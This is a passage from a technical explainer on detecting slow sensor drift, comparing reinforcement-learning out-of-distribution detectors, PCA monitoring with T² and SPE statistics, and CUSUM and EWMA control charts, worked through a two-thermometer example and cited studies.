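*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), by the same team, extended the test to more controllers. It compared 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. Only three of the tasks included gradual drift, because severe changes made the other three simulations numerically unstable. Among the tasks, Acrobot is a swinging two-link arm and Breakout is a small version of the video game. The table gives AUROC values for five of the detectors, averaged over five severities.

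| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Time-series features | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| CUSUM | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

On LunarLander, PEDM scored well below the earlier 0.869, though the new average also includes milder faults and more controllers. Ensemble disagreement did about as well as guessing on LunarLander and Acrobot. It is calculated without comparing the predictions with what happens next, so it can miss a change in the machine if the inputs remain familiar.

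### What AUROC hides about alarms

PEDM can have a high AUROC on gradual drift and still have an average delay of 326 steps out of 334, because AUROC measures performance across all possible thresholds, while a working alarm uses only one.

Thermometer A can illustrate the difference. On day 159, it reads about 3.2 °C high, and an upper limit on its reading has an AUROC of 0.87, almost the same as PEDM's. The choice of limit then determines what the operator experiences:

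| Alarm when A reads above | False-positive rate | Drifted readings detected on day 159 |
|---|---|---|
| 69.9 °C | 52% | 95% |
| 72.6 °C | 10% | 62% |
| 74.7 °C | 1% | 23% |
| 76.2 °C | 0.1% | 7% |

The benchmark shows a similar tradeoff. To flag 95% of PEDM's scores during gradual drift, Mittag and colleagues would have had to accept a false-positive rate of 49%. They used a much stricter threshold, which prevented most false alarms but also most detections.

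AUROC also ignores the order of the scores in time. Suppose two detectors each give abnormal scores on 100 steps of a run, one immediately after the fault starts and the other only at the end. They can have the same AUROC, even though the first detector would raise an alarm much earlier. Gradual drift tends to produce high scores late, when the fault has grown.

A detector based on time-series features, such as the average and spread over a short window, raised its first alarm on gradual drift after 81 steps. Its AUROC was 0.799, lower than PEDM's. But comparing its delay with PEDM's is unfair, because its threshold was a high percentile of its scores on normal data, while PEDM's threshold was the maximum.

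The follow-up set nearly all thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay fell to 12.5 steps. That average covers four other faults, including random sensor noise and a stuck actuator, none of which grows gradually. The new threshold also produced alarms on about 5% of normal steps. If those alarms were independent, one would come every 20 steps on average without any fault. CUSUM had almost the same false-positive rate, but its delay was 183 steps, which suggests that its alarms came in long bursts.

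A detector's AUROC can also be misleadingly high if its scores rise during normal runs. In the first benchmark, a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories separate had an average AUROC of 0.90 when the team compared scores after each fault with scores before it. But it also scored late steps higher than early ones 81% of the time in fault-free runs. When the team compared each faulty step with the same step in a matching fault-free run, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.54.

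Researchers can make this comparison easily in simulation by repeating a run without the fault. They can't rerun last summer at a real plant with thermometer A still accurate. If A drifts from winter to summer, a detector may seem to respond to the drift when it is responding to the change in season.

### A favourable case from a particle accelerator

A distance score can respond clearly when a gradual change alters the joint pattern of many measurements. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) simulated a particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. They wanted the system to switch to extremum seeking, a slower but more adaptable method, when the beam became unfamiliar. Extremum seeking makes small adjustments guided by a measured performance score, so it doesn't need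 a model of the accelerator.

Each input profile gives the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, for a total of 16,000 numbers. Saxena and Scheinker trained a variational autoencoder on 680,000 simulated profiles to compress each one into three numbers. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance between a new profile's three numbers and the centre of the normal distribution.

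In the test, one magnet moved up to a metre along the beamline, after staying fixed in training. The beam profiles became jagged and too wide, which in a real accelerator could send particles into the pipe wall. The distance score rose from roughly 2–4 in the main cluster of normal profiles to about 5–6 at large displacements, and the error in rebuilding the profiles also grew. The network never received the magnet's position, so the change was detectable from the beam measurements alone.

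It isn't clear how well a threshold would separate the two groups. The proposed switch uses the squared distance, but the reported scores may be ordinary distances. The method assumes that the three compressed numbers follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. Under that assumption, 17% of normal profiles would score above 5 and 11% above 6 if the scores are squared distances. If they are ordinary distances, only about one normal profile in 65,000 would score above 5. Saxena and Scheinker do not report a false-positive rate or a detection delay, and they leave tests of the complete switching system to future work.

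The result also concerns a real change in the beam, which the instruments measured accurately. A single drifting instrument among many might produce an unusual pattern too, much as A's disagreement with thermometer B does. But switching controllers would not necessarily help, because the fallback method, extremum seeking, relies on a measured performance score. If the faulty instrument contributes to that score, it will optimize for the wrong target.

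### From simulated seconds to months in a plant

A full run of 1,000 steps represents about 8 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d and 50 seconds for HalfCheetah and Ant. A lunar-lander run lasts about 10 seconds. Researchers speed up the fault so that its effect is visible in that time. Detection depends on how much the error grows between readings, compared with normal variation, and on how many readings the detector can use.

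Seven hundred daily readings from thermometer A would take almost two years, by which time the thermometer would read 14 °C too high. At one reading every 30 seconds, 700 readings would take about six hours, and A would drift by only 0.005 °C. A detector that needs several hundred steps in a simulation could therefore be far too slow in one plant and have almost no drift to detect in another.

The simulations also give detectors an unusually good reference period. Hong's detectors use the 300 steps just before the drift, when the robot is repeating the same movement under the same conditions. A plant would need a reference period from months earlier to exclude the drift, and the weather, materials and equipment may have changed since then. Short runs probably make these detectors look more reliable than they would be over a year.

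Detection delays in these runs are even harder to apply to a plant, because the consequences develop at different speeds. Hopper falls within a fraction of a second, so a detector has to act on a few dozen readings. A's error takes 50 days to reach 1 °C, which leaves time to compare it with B or recalibrate it.

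## When can PCA monitoring with T² and SPE see a drifting sensor?

PCA monitoring can detect a drifting sensor early if other sensors in the plant carry nearly the same information, because the drift breaks the normal correlation between their readings long before the sensor's own value looks unusual. For a sensor unrelated to the others, PCA has almost no advantage over checking that sensor's readings alone.

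### Building the model

Engineers collect N samples from m sensors during a reference period and arrange them in a matrix with one row per sample and one column per sensor. They subtract each column's average and usually divide by its standard deviation, so that the choice of units doesn't matter. The resulting matrix X has covariance matrix XᵀX / (N − 1).

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of readings, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction. PCA keeps the l directions with the largest variance, called principal components, as the columns of a loading matrix P. It then splits each new sample x into two parts:

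x̂ = PPᵀx (the part that the model explains)

x̃ = x − x̂ (the residual)

PCA splits a measurement vector into a part in the principal subspace, where most normal variation happens, and a part in the residual subspace, where healthy data vary little.

Thermometers A and B from the two-thermometer example have the same spread, so their readings can stay in °C, as differences from 70 °C. The direction of largest variance is (A + B) / √2, with a variance of 8.04. The other direction, (A − B) / √2, has a variance of 0.04 because subtracting the readings removes the tank's temperature. The first component therefore captures 99.5% of the total variance.

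### The two statistics and their limits

T² measures how far a sample lies from the average within the principal subspace, and SPE measures how far it lies outside that subspace:

T² = t₁² / λ₁ + … + tₗ² / λₗ

SPE = ‖x̃‖²

Here tᵢ is the sample's position along component i. For the two thermometers, T² is (A + B)² / 16.08 and SPE is (A − B)² / 2. If the tank warms up, both readings rise and only T² increases. If the readings start to differ, SPE increases.

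With bell-shaped data and a long reference period, the T² limit comes from the chi-squared distribution with l degrees of freedom. For one component and a 1% false-positive rate it is 6.63. With fewer samples, engineers use a slightly higher limit based on the F-distribution:

T² limit = l(N − 1) / (N − l) × F(l, N − l)

The SPE limit depends on the eigenvalues that the model leaves out. J. E. Jackson and G. S. Mudholkar published a common approximation in 1979:

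SPE limit = θ₁ × [z√(2θ₂h²) / θ₁ + 1 + θ₂h(h − 1) / θ₁²]^(1/h)

Here θᵢ is the sum of the omitted eigenvalues, each raised to the power i, h is 1 − 2θ₁θ₃ / (3θ₂²), and z is 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. For A and B, the only omitted eigenvalue is 0.04, and the formula gives 0.263. The exact limit is 0.265.

Real data rarely meet the assumptions behind calculated limits, so many engineers estimate the limits from data instead. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) splits the normal data in two, fits the model on one part and sets each limit from the upper tail of the scores on the other. The split is needed because a model fits its training data better than new data. In *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, Tamura and Tsujita took limits designed for a 5% false-positive rate and tested them on 10,000 new normal samples from a simulated plant.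 For several models with many components, the actual rate was about 40%.

A monitoring system usually raises an alarm if either T² or SPE exceeds its limit. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate is about 2%.

### How large a fault must be

The standard analysis writes a faulty sample as

x = x* + fξ

where x* is what healthy sensors would have read, ξ is a direction of length 1 and f is the size of the fault. For an error in A alone, ξ is (1, 0) and f is the error in °C. In a drift, f grows while ξ stays the same.

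Dunia and Qin (1998), in *Joint diagnosis of process and sensor faults using principal component analysis*, derived conditions under which such a fault is detectable. For SPE the argument is short. Let δ be the square root of the SPE limit, and let ξ̃ be the residual part of ξ. The fault moves the residual by f‖ξ̃‖. The healthy part of the residual may point the opposite way and cancel some of this movement, but if it was within its limit, it can cancel at most δ. An alarm is therefore certain if

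f‖ξ̃‖ > 2δ.

Detection is certain only while the healthy part stays within its own limit, which it does on 99% of days here. Bell-shaped noise has no upper bound, so no fault is detectable with a probability of exactly 100%, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults*. They also prove the matching result for T² computed on all the sensors, and show that a smaller fault is not guaranteed to be detected. Mnassri, El Adel and Ouladsine, in *Generalization and analysis of sufficient conditions for PCA-based fault detectability and isolability*, extend the condition to other squared-distance statistics, including one that combines T² and SPE.

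A fault half as large, with f‖ξ̃‖ = δ, moves the average residual to the limit. If there is only one residual direction, about half the samples then trigger an alarm.

For thermometer A, ‖ξ̃‖ is 1/√2, or 0.71, and δ is 0.515 °C. The average residual reaches the SPE limit when A reads 0.73 °C high, on day 36. Detection becomes certain, in this restricted sense, at 1.46 °C on day 73. For T², the average reaches its limit only when the error is 10.3 °C, after more than 500 days.

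| Day of drift | Error in A | Chance of an SPE alarm that day | Chance of a T² alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 °C | 3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.4 °C | 12% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1 °C | 83% | 1.2% |
| 73 | 1.46 °C | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2 °C | almost 100% | 2.0% |
| 365 | 7.3 °C | almost 100% | 23% |

T² does worse than a check on A alone, which needed an error of 5.2 °C. The principal component essentially averages the two thermometers, so B's correct reading halves the effect of A's error.

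The first SPE alarm will probably come before day 36, because each day brings another chance of one. The chance of at least one alarm reaches about 50% by day 18, when A reads only 0.36 °C high. But a healthy pair also has a 17% chance of at least one alarm in 18 days, so an operator could reasonably dismiss the first alarm.

SPE also detects the stuck sensor, whose distance scores looked perfectly normal. If A sticks at 70.4 °C while the tank's temperature keeps varying, B's reading differs from A's by more than 0.73 °C on 72% of days.

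These calculations compare A with a fixed reference period, so detection depends on the size of the error, regardless of how fast it grew. A drift ten times slower would reach the SPE limit at the same 0.73 °C, after about a year.

### Faults that SPE cannot detect at any size

If a fault's direction lies entirely in the principal subspace, ξ̃ is zero. SPE then stays the same however large f becomes.

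Suppose A and B are the same model, sit in the same hot pipe and both drift upwards by 0.02 °C a day. Their difference doesn't change, so SPE gives no warning. T² responds as it would if the tank were warming up, and its average reaches the limit only when both thermometers read about 5.2 °C high. Partly shared drift also causes a long delay. If B drifts by 0.015 °C a day, the difference grows by only 0.005 °C a day and reaches 0.73 °C after 146 days, when A already reads 2.9 °C high.

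SPE also misses a fault in a single sensor if that sensor has a component to itself. *Fault Detection and Isolation with Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Tharrault, Mourot and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with four variables. The second equals the first, the third is −2 times the first, and the fourth is independent noise. With two components kept, one for the three related variables and one for the fourth, the squared length of ξ̃ for a fault in each variable is 0.83, 0.83, 0.33 and 0.00. SPE can therefore detect faults in the first three variables, though a fault in the third must be about 1.6 times as large as one in the first. It can never detect a fault in the fourth. In the paper's larger example, with eight variables and four components, the squared length is again 0.00 for the one unrelated variable.

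These values come from the model alone, so engineers can calculate them before any fault occurs. *Sensitivity analysis for PCA-based chiller sensor fault detection* (2016) used this calculation to define an "undetectable boundary" for each sensor in a working refrigeration chiller, and found that the boundary differed between sensors in the same model.

Detectors built from physical equations miss some faults for a similar reason. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) considers a system whose starting state is unknown. Each possible starting state would produce its own pattern of later readings. A fault whose effect resembles one of these patterns is almost entirely hidden, because a different starting state explains the data nearly as well. In PCA monitoring, normal plant variation can hide a sensor drift that resembles it in the same way.

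### How many components to keep

The number of components determines which faults fall in the residual subspace and how much normal noise is there to mask them. Suppose the engineers add a flow meter whose readings are unrelated to the tank's temperature, and scale all three sensors to equal variance. The table shows how large the error in A must be for the drift alone to bring each statistic to its 99% limit.

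| Components kept | Error needed for SPE | Error needed for T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 °C | 10.3 °C |
| 2 | 0.73 °C | 12.2 °C |
| 3 | never, because SPE is always zero | 0.95 °C |

With one component, the flow meter's normal variation falls in the residual subspace and raises the SPE limit, so A can drift ten times as far before SPE exceeds it. Adding a second component removes that variation from SPE. With three components, there is no residual, and T² includes the difference between A and B, scaled by its small normal variance.

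PCA monitoring does not improve the detection of drift in the flow meter. In the two-component model, T² detects a flow meter error only when it reaches 3.0 standard deviations of the flow reading, whereas a simple limit on that reading would detect it at 2.6.

Tamura and Tsujita found the same pattern with 16 sensors in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Four common rules for choosing the number of components gave 2, 3, 5 and 8, but for a drifting pressure sensor, SPE was most sensitive with 12 components and T² with 14. They attribute this to a component that points almost along the fault's direction. SPE responds to the fault until the model includes that component, and then the signal moves to T².

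*A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction* (Dunia and Qin, 1998) proposes choosing the number of components that best allows the other sensors to reconstruct a faulty one. In Tamura and Tsujita's test, this rule gave 11 components for the drifting pressure sensor, close to the best choice for SPE. But it gave only 2 for all the faults together, because one flow sensor was hard to reconstruct with more. Tamura and Tsujita suggest running several models with different numbers of components at once if there is enough computing power. That would cause more false alarms unless the engineers also raised the alarm limits.

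### Redundancy in practice

SPE relies on redundancy among sensors. The simplest case is two thermometers in one tank, but several different instruments can also provide redundancy if physical laws relate their readings.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Error Correcting Method for Magnetic-Array-Type Current Sensors in Multi-Core Cable Applications*, used SPE to detect sensor errors as small as 0.2% in laboratory experiments. They placed magnetic field sensors around a cable containing three conductors. Readings from any three sensors are enough to calculate the three currents, so a larger array provides many estimates of each current. They applied SPE to these estimates. If one sensor drifts, the estimates that use it change by different amounts, while the rest stay the same.

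The loads on the three conductors vary independently, so the correlations between the raw sensor readings change even when every sensor is healthy. An ordinary PCA model would either treat these changes as faults or need limits too wide to detect small errors. The team therefore compared estimates of the same current, which must agree whatever the loads are.

Few plants have relations that exact. PCA also fits only straight-line relations between sensors, so if the real relation is curved, the misfit adds to the residual and raises the limit. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on the Tennessee Eastman process in which PCA missed every simulated fault, while methods that allow curved relations did not. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) reports that PCA clearly flagged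 a plant shutdown and restart but had limited sensitivity to subtler instabilities.

Faults in the reference data also weaken SPE. Tharrault and colleagues simulated sensor errors in a quarter of their training samples, and ordinary PCA then could not detect the faults. They recovered the right model by giving little weight to observations far from the rest. Slow drift would probably be harder to remove this way, because there is no gap between the drifted readings and the healthy ones.

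Drift in the reference data would make the two-thermometer model much slower to detect later drift. If A drifted from 0 to 4 °C high during a 200-day reference period, PCA would treat disagreements of about 0 to 4 °C as normal. After recalibration, a new drift in A would have to reach about 5.2 °C before the average residual met the SPE limit (calculated for bell-shaped data), which would take about 260 days instead of 36.

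### What feedback control changes

Controllers change how much each reading varies, and therefore how large a fault must be to be detected. Sun and Qin studied this effect in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control* (2018). Earlier analyses had assumed that the healthy part of the data varies equally during the reference period and during the fault. Sun and Qin let the controller change between the two periods and asked how far the best possible controller could reduce the fault size needed for detection.

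Their first simulation has one controlled reading, y, and one control action, u, which vary independently. The PCA model keeps only one component, u itself, so SPE reduces to y² and T² to u². The 95% limit for SPE is 6.56. Its square root, δ, is 2.56, and detection is certain only if y shifts by at least 2δ, or 5.12.

A controller can't hold y constant, because its action takes effect one step late. The lowest achievable standard deviation is 1, compared with 1.28 under the original controller. Sun and Qin allow for two of these minimum standard deviations, which lowers the required shift to 2.56 + 2 × 1 = 4.56. In simulations with a shift of 4.56, 94.3% of faulty samples triggered alarms under the original controller and 97.7% under the best one.

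Retuning the controller made a much bigger difference when the fault was in the actuator. A bias of 2.05 in u barely exceeds the T² limit of 2, and the controller's constant adjustments kept nearly half the faulty samples from triggering an alarm. When the controller's gain was set to zero, u stopped varying and every faulty sample triggered an alarm. Few plants could run without feedback for long, so this setting would suit a short test better than continuous monitoring.

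Sun and Qin also simulated a distillation column with two controlled product compositions. Normally one rises as the other falls, so a fault that raises both lies in the residual subspace. Even with the best controller, detection requires a combined shift of 4.655, which their example fault, at about 4.67, barely exceeds. Reducing the variation in the fault's direction improved detection but increased the variation in the perpendicular direction, which made control somewhat worse.

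Their analysis assumes that the controller doesn't affect the size of the fault. That assumption fails when the controller uses the drifting thermometer, A, because integral action holds A's reading at 70 °C and lets the tank cool. But as long as B is outside the loop, its reading falls by the full error in A. The difference between the two readings is then the same as without control, and SPE still reaches its limit at 0.73 °C. An operator, however, would see A steady and B falling, and might wrongly suspect B.

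### Six faults in a dissolved-oxygen sensor

In *Data Driven Detection of Different Dissolved Oxygen Sensor Faults*, Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested PCA monitoring on a simulated municipal wastewater plant. Bacteria in the plant need oxygen to break down pollutants, so a controller with integral action adjusts the air supply to hold dissolved oxygen at 2 mg/L. In each test, the controller received the faulty sensor's reading.

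The PCA model used 20 variables and 8 components, fitted to 40 days of normal operation sampled every 15 minutes. T² and SPE both had 99% limits.

| Fault | How Luca and colleagues simulated it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | reads 1.5 mg/L high | among the fastest |
| Complete failure | stuck at 0.1 or 6 mg/L | among the fastest |
| Fixed value | stuck at 2.2 mg/L | about 1.5 hours |
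| Wrong gain | reads 1.4 times the true value, phased in | roughly 3 hours |
| Loss of accuracy | large random errors | about 4 hours |
| Drift | error grows steadily from zero | 5.5 or 8.75 hours |

PCA monitoring quickly detected the sensor stuck at 2.2 mg/L, even though its reading looked plausible. The reading stayed too high, so the controller kept reducing the air supply, and conditions in the plant soon changed. Drift took longest to detect because its error started at zero. SPE was more effective than T² at detecting drift, as in the two-thermometer example.

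PCA took longer to detect the drift than the bias, but it probably detected the drift at a much smaller error. The simulation's other settings are in days, so the drift was probably 0.05 mg/L a day. At that rate, the error after 5.5 hours would have been only about 0.01 mg/L, less than a hundredth of the bias.

Real plants are unlikely to match that sensitivity. None of the 3,840 normal samples used for fitting exceeded either limit, although about 38 should exceed a true 99% limit. Luca and colleagues give no false-positive rate for new normal data. The simulation used dry-weather data, so rain did not disturb the pattern. In an earlier study they cite, detecting drift from a clogged oxygen sensor took more than a day.

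The 20 variables also describe the water and sludge leaving the final settling tank, downstream of the sensor. The model therefore detected how the controller's wrong decisions affected the plant, and a genuine change in the plant could have similar effects. A working system would need to estimate some of the variables, such as the concentrations of different bacteria, and Luca and colleagues acknowledge that this might be necessary.

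### Small faults in the principal subspace

When no other sensor correlates closely with a drifting sensor, most of the drifting sensor's error falls in the principal subspace, where normal variation is large and T² responds weakly. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) shows that a small, lasting shift there may have little effect. During the fault, T² rose slightly on average but crossed its limit at only one isolated observation, and SPE never crossed its limit. Both statistics used one observation at a time.

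Harmouche, Delpha and Diallo (2014), in *Incipient Fault Detection and Diagnosis Based on Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, compare distributions instead. They take the recent positions along each principal component, estimate their probability density p, and measure its difference from the density q in the reference period:

KL(p, q) = ∫ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)) dt

The divergence is zero if the densities are identical and grows if the average, spread or shape changes. In simulations, it detected incipient faults that distance statistics such as T² missed.

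For two bell curves with the same variance λ whose averages differ by Δ, the divergence is Δ² / 2λ. An error of 1 °C in A moves the average position along the principal component by 0.71, which gives a divergence of 0.03. Estimates from 30 healthy readings typically diverge from the reference by about 0.03 by chance, and a 1% false-positive rate requires a limit of roughly 0.15. The average error in the window must therefore reach about 2.2 °C before the divergence crosses the limit. This is much smaller than the 10.3 °C that T² needs, but three times what SPE needs from a single pair of readings.

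Most of the improvement over T² comes from pooling 30 readings. The same test on the difference between A and B would need an average error of only 0.16 °C to detect the drift. *Enhancement of Incipient Fault Detection and Estimation using the Multivariate Kullback-Leibler Divergence* compares the joint distribution of all the variables, without first reducing them to a few components, and reports better results than the PCA version. That fits the two-thermometer example, where the direction PCA discards holds more than 99% of the evidence of drift.

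The divergence can also be used to estimate a fault's size, as in the second part of *Incipient fault detection and diagnosis based on Kullback–Leibler divergence*. But Youssef, Delpha and Diallo, in *Performances Theoretical Model-Based Optimization for Incipient Fault Detection with KL Divergence*, caution that performance depends heavily on the alarm threshold and on how large the fault is relative to the noise. For a thermometer without a partner, the tank's own temperature swings count as noise, and a longer window is the main way to reduce their effect.

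## How much sooner do CUSUM and EWMA charts notice a slow drift?

A CUSUM or EWMA chart of the difference between thermometers A and B raises its first alarm on about day 16 or 17 of the drift, on average. A limit on single daily differences, set to give false alarms equally rarely, takes until about day 25. Without B, the two charts take about 55 days and the single-reading limit takes 96, so adding a second sensor shortens the delay more than using past readings does.

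### How the charts accumulate small errors

Both charts use a standardized reading z, which is the reading minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. For the difference A − B, z is (A − B) / 0.283 °C, so each day of drift adds 0.071 to z.

A CUSUM chart for upward errors keeps a running total:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each day pulls the total back towards zero while the sensors are healthy, so ordinary noise rarely builds up. A second total does the same for downward errors. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting k to half the size of the shift that matters, so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

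With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the drift adds nothing to the total for the first seven days, because z is still below 0.5. After that the total grows faster every day. It reaches 1.0 on day 12, 2.5 on day 15 and 5.5 on day 19, when the alarm sounds.

The EWMA chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, keeps a running average instead:

Zₙ = λzₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁

The EWMA chart raises an alarm when Z leaves the range ±L√(λ / (2 − λ)). The square root is the standard deviation that Z settles to when readings are independent, and L is the number of these standard deviations Z can move from zero before the alarm. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is small, Z depends on many past readings, while at λ = 1 the chart checks each reading on its own.

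*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) matched an EWMA with λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856 to the CUSUM above. On A − B, this EWMA raises an alarm when the smoothed difference exceeds 0.22 °C. The smoothed difference eventually lags the drift by about 6.5 days, or 0.13 °C, but the narrow limit more than makes up for this.

### Choosing limits by average run length

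Engineers tune both charts by average run length, the mean number of readings until an alarm. They want it long without a fault and short with one. For a CUSUM that looks for errors in one direction, Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the run length without a fault:

average run length ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives 938 days between false alarms. Running an upward and a downward CUSUM together doubles the false alarm rate, which shortens the interval to about 469 days. Lucas and Saccucci calculated 465 days for both this pair and the matched EWMA.

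Raising the CUSUM threshold reduces false alarms with little extra delay. In Bourazas's table for k = 0.5, raising the threshold h from 4.4 to 5.1 doubles the one-sided run length from 500 to 1,000. By day 19 of the drift, the CUSUM total is growing by more than 0.8 a day, so the extra 0.7 delays the alarm by less than a day.

Even with an average of 465 days to a false alarm, a healthy pair of thermometers has about a 54% chance of at least one in a year. This estimate relies on Lucas and Saccucci's finding that, apart from very short runs, the time to a false alarm is distributed almost as if the risk were the same at every reading.

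### A fair comparison on A and B

Without noise, the CUSUM alarms on day 19, and the difference between A and B reaches the 99% limit for a single reading on day 36. This comparison is misleading for two reasons. First, the 99% limit gives a false alarm every 100 days on average, while the CUSUM gives one every 465 days. To match the CUSUM's false alarm rate, the single-reading limit has to rise from 2.58 to 3.07 standard deviations, or 0.87 °C, which the drift alone reaches on day 43.

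The second is that noise in real readings usually triggers a single-reading limit long before the average difference reaches it. The table therefore includes noise and gives the average day of the first alarm for rules that all have about 465 days between false alarms.

| Quantity monitored | Single-reading limit | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | day 25 | day 16 | day 17 |
| A alone | day 96 | day 54 | day 56 |

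(The first two columns of days are interpolated from published run-length tables. The CUSUM days are estimates based on tables for slightly different settings.)

CUSUM and EWMA charts, which combine past readings with the current one, detect the drift in A − B eight or nine days sooner than a limit on single readings. A reads about 0.32 °C too high when the EWMA chart alarms, compared with 0.49 °C when the single-reading limit does.

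When A is monitored alone, its daily drift is only 0.01 standard deviations, and the EWMA alarms when A reads 1.1 °C high. Compared with a single-reading limit on A, the alarm comes about 40 days earlier with memory of past readings, about 70 days earlier with B added, and 80 days earlier with both.

The result for A alone also assumes that no controller acts on its reading. If integral action keeps the reading about 0.02 °C above the setpoint, the shift stays at only a tenth of the sensor's noise. The CUSUM's average run length then falls from 465 days to about 350, however large the true error is. The chart on A − B still works, as long as B is outside the control loop.

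### Run lengths for faster and slower drifts

Most research on control charts concerns sudden shifts, but statisticians have studied linear drift since the 1980s. A. F. Bissell did early work on it, and F. F. Gan published methods for EWMA and CUSUM charts in 1991 and 1992. Knoth outlines Gan's method in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*. The method treats the drift as stopping after m readings, with the error constant from then on, which makes the remaining run length easy to calculate. It then works backwards one reading at a time to the start of the drift, and repeats the calculation with larger values of m until the result stops changing.

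Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, used a similar method to compare several kinds of chart. Knoth reproduces their results in the software guides *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. The table gives some of these results for charts with 465 readings between false alarms, with drift and error in standard deviations.

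| Drift per reading | Readings to alarm, single-reading limit | Readings to alarm, EWMA | Average error when the EWMA alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 77 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 0.032 | 44 | 26 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 0.32 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Slower drift takes longer to detect, but the sensor's error at the alarm is smaller because the chart has more readings to average. The advantage of using past readings shrinks as drift speeds up, and at one standard deviation per reading, a limit on single readings detects the drift slightly sooner.

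CUSUM and EWMA charts use past readings as well as the current one, which helps much more with a small sudden shift than with a slow drift. Lucas and Saccucci found that an EWMA needs about 11 readings on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while a limit on single readings needs 55. A drift keeps growing, so it eventually becomes large enough for the single-reading limit to catch too.

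CUSUM and EWMA charts detect slow drift about equally fast. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five kinds of chart under drift. Knoth reproduces some of its run lengths for one-sided charts with about 1,730 readings between false alarms. At a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per reading, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 took 62 readings to signal and a comparable EWMA took 59. The CUSUM's allowance, k, matters more when drift is very slow. At 0.001 per reading, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 took 231 readings, compared with 317 for k = 0.75. At 0.1 per reading, the larger allowance was about one reading faster.

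Such tables need cautious reading when the drift is very slow. Gan calculated that a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 takes an average of 475 readings to raise an alarm at a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per reading. By then, the error has reached only 0.05 standard deviations. By Siegmund's formula, the same chart would raise a false alarm about every 740 readings without any drift, so many of its alarms would have occurred even if the sensor had not drifted.

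Some newer charts add extra rules, such as an alarm after two successive values beyond a lower limit. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) corrected the alarm limits in one such proposal and repeated the comparison by simulation. It found no convincing reason to give up the standard CUSUM with k = 0.5.

### What the optimality theorem covers

CUSUM's reputation as the best possible chart rests on a theorem that George Moustakides proved in 1986. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all rules with at least a given run length between false alarms. The worst case covers every possible change time and every possible set of earlier readings. The theorem assumes that readings are independent, that their distribution changes once and then stays the same, and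 that the designer knows both distributions.

A drift violates the second assumption, and the mathematics shows why this matters. For a sudden shift of size δ, each reading adds δ(z − δ/2) to the evidence for a fault. This amount doesn't depend on when the shift began, so one running total is enough. For a drift of s per reading, the m-th reading after the start adds

sm(z − sm/2)

Moving the assumed starting date by a day changes m for every later reading, so the software has to calculate a separate total for each possible starting date.

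*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) limits this work by considering only starting dates within a recent window. It proves that the chart's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. A second version estimates unknown features of the change, such as its speed, from the data. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) develops related tests for many sensors at once, in which sensors with little sign of drift contribute little to the total.

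The theory by Liang and colleagues also gives a rule of thumb for drift. The expected evidence after n readings is about s²n³/6, because each new reading is more informative than the last. An alarm requires evidence of about ln R, where R is the average number of readings between false alarms. The delay is therefore roughly

n ≈ (6 ln R / s²)^(1/3)

The formula gives a detection delay of 19 days for A − B. The actual charts average 16 or 17 days, since the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. It is more useful for estimating how the delay changes with drift speed and false alarm rate. A drift ten times slower should take about 4.6 times as long to detect, close to the factor of 4.1 in the table between drifts of 0.1 and 0.01. Making false alarms ten times rarer should lengthen the delay by only about 11%.

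### Averaging several sensors at once

The multivariate EWMA applies the same smoothing to a whole set of readings. If x holds the sensors' deviations from their normal averages and Σ is their covariance matrix, the chart calculates

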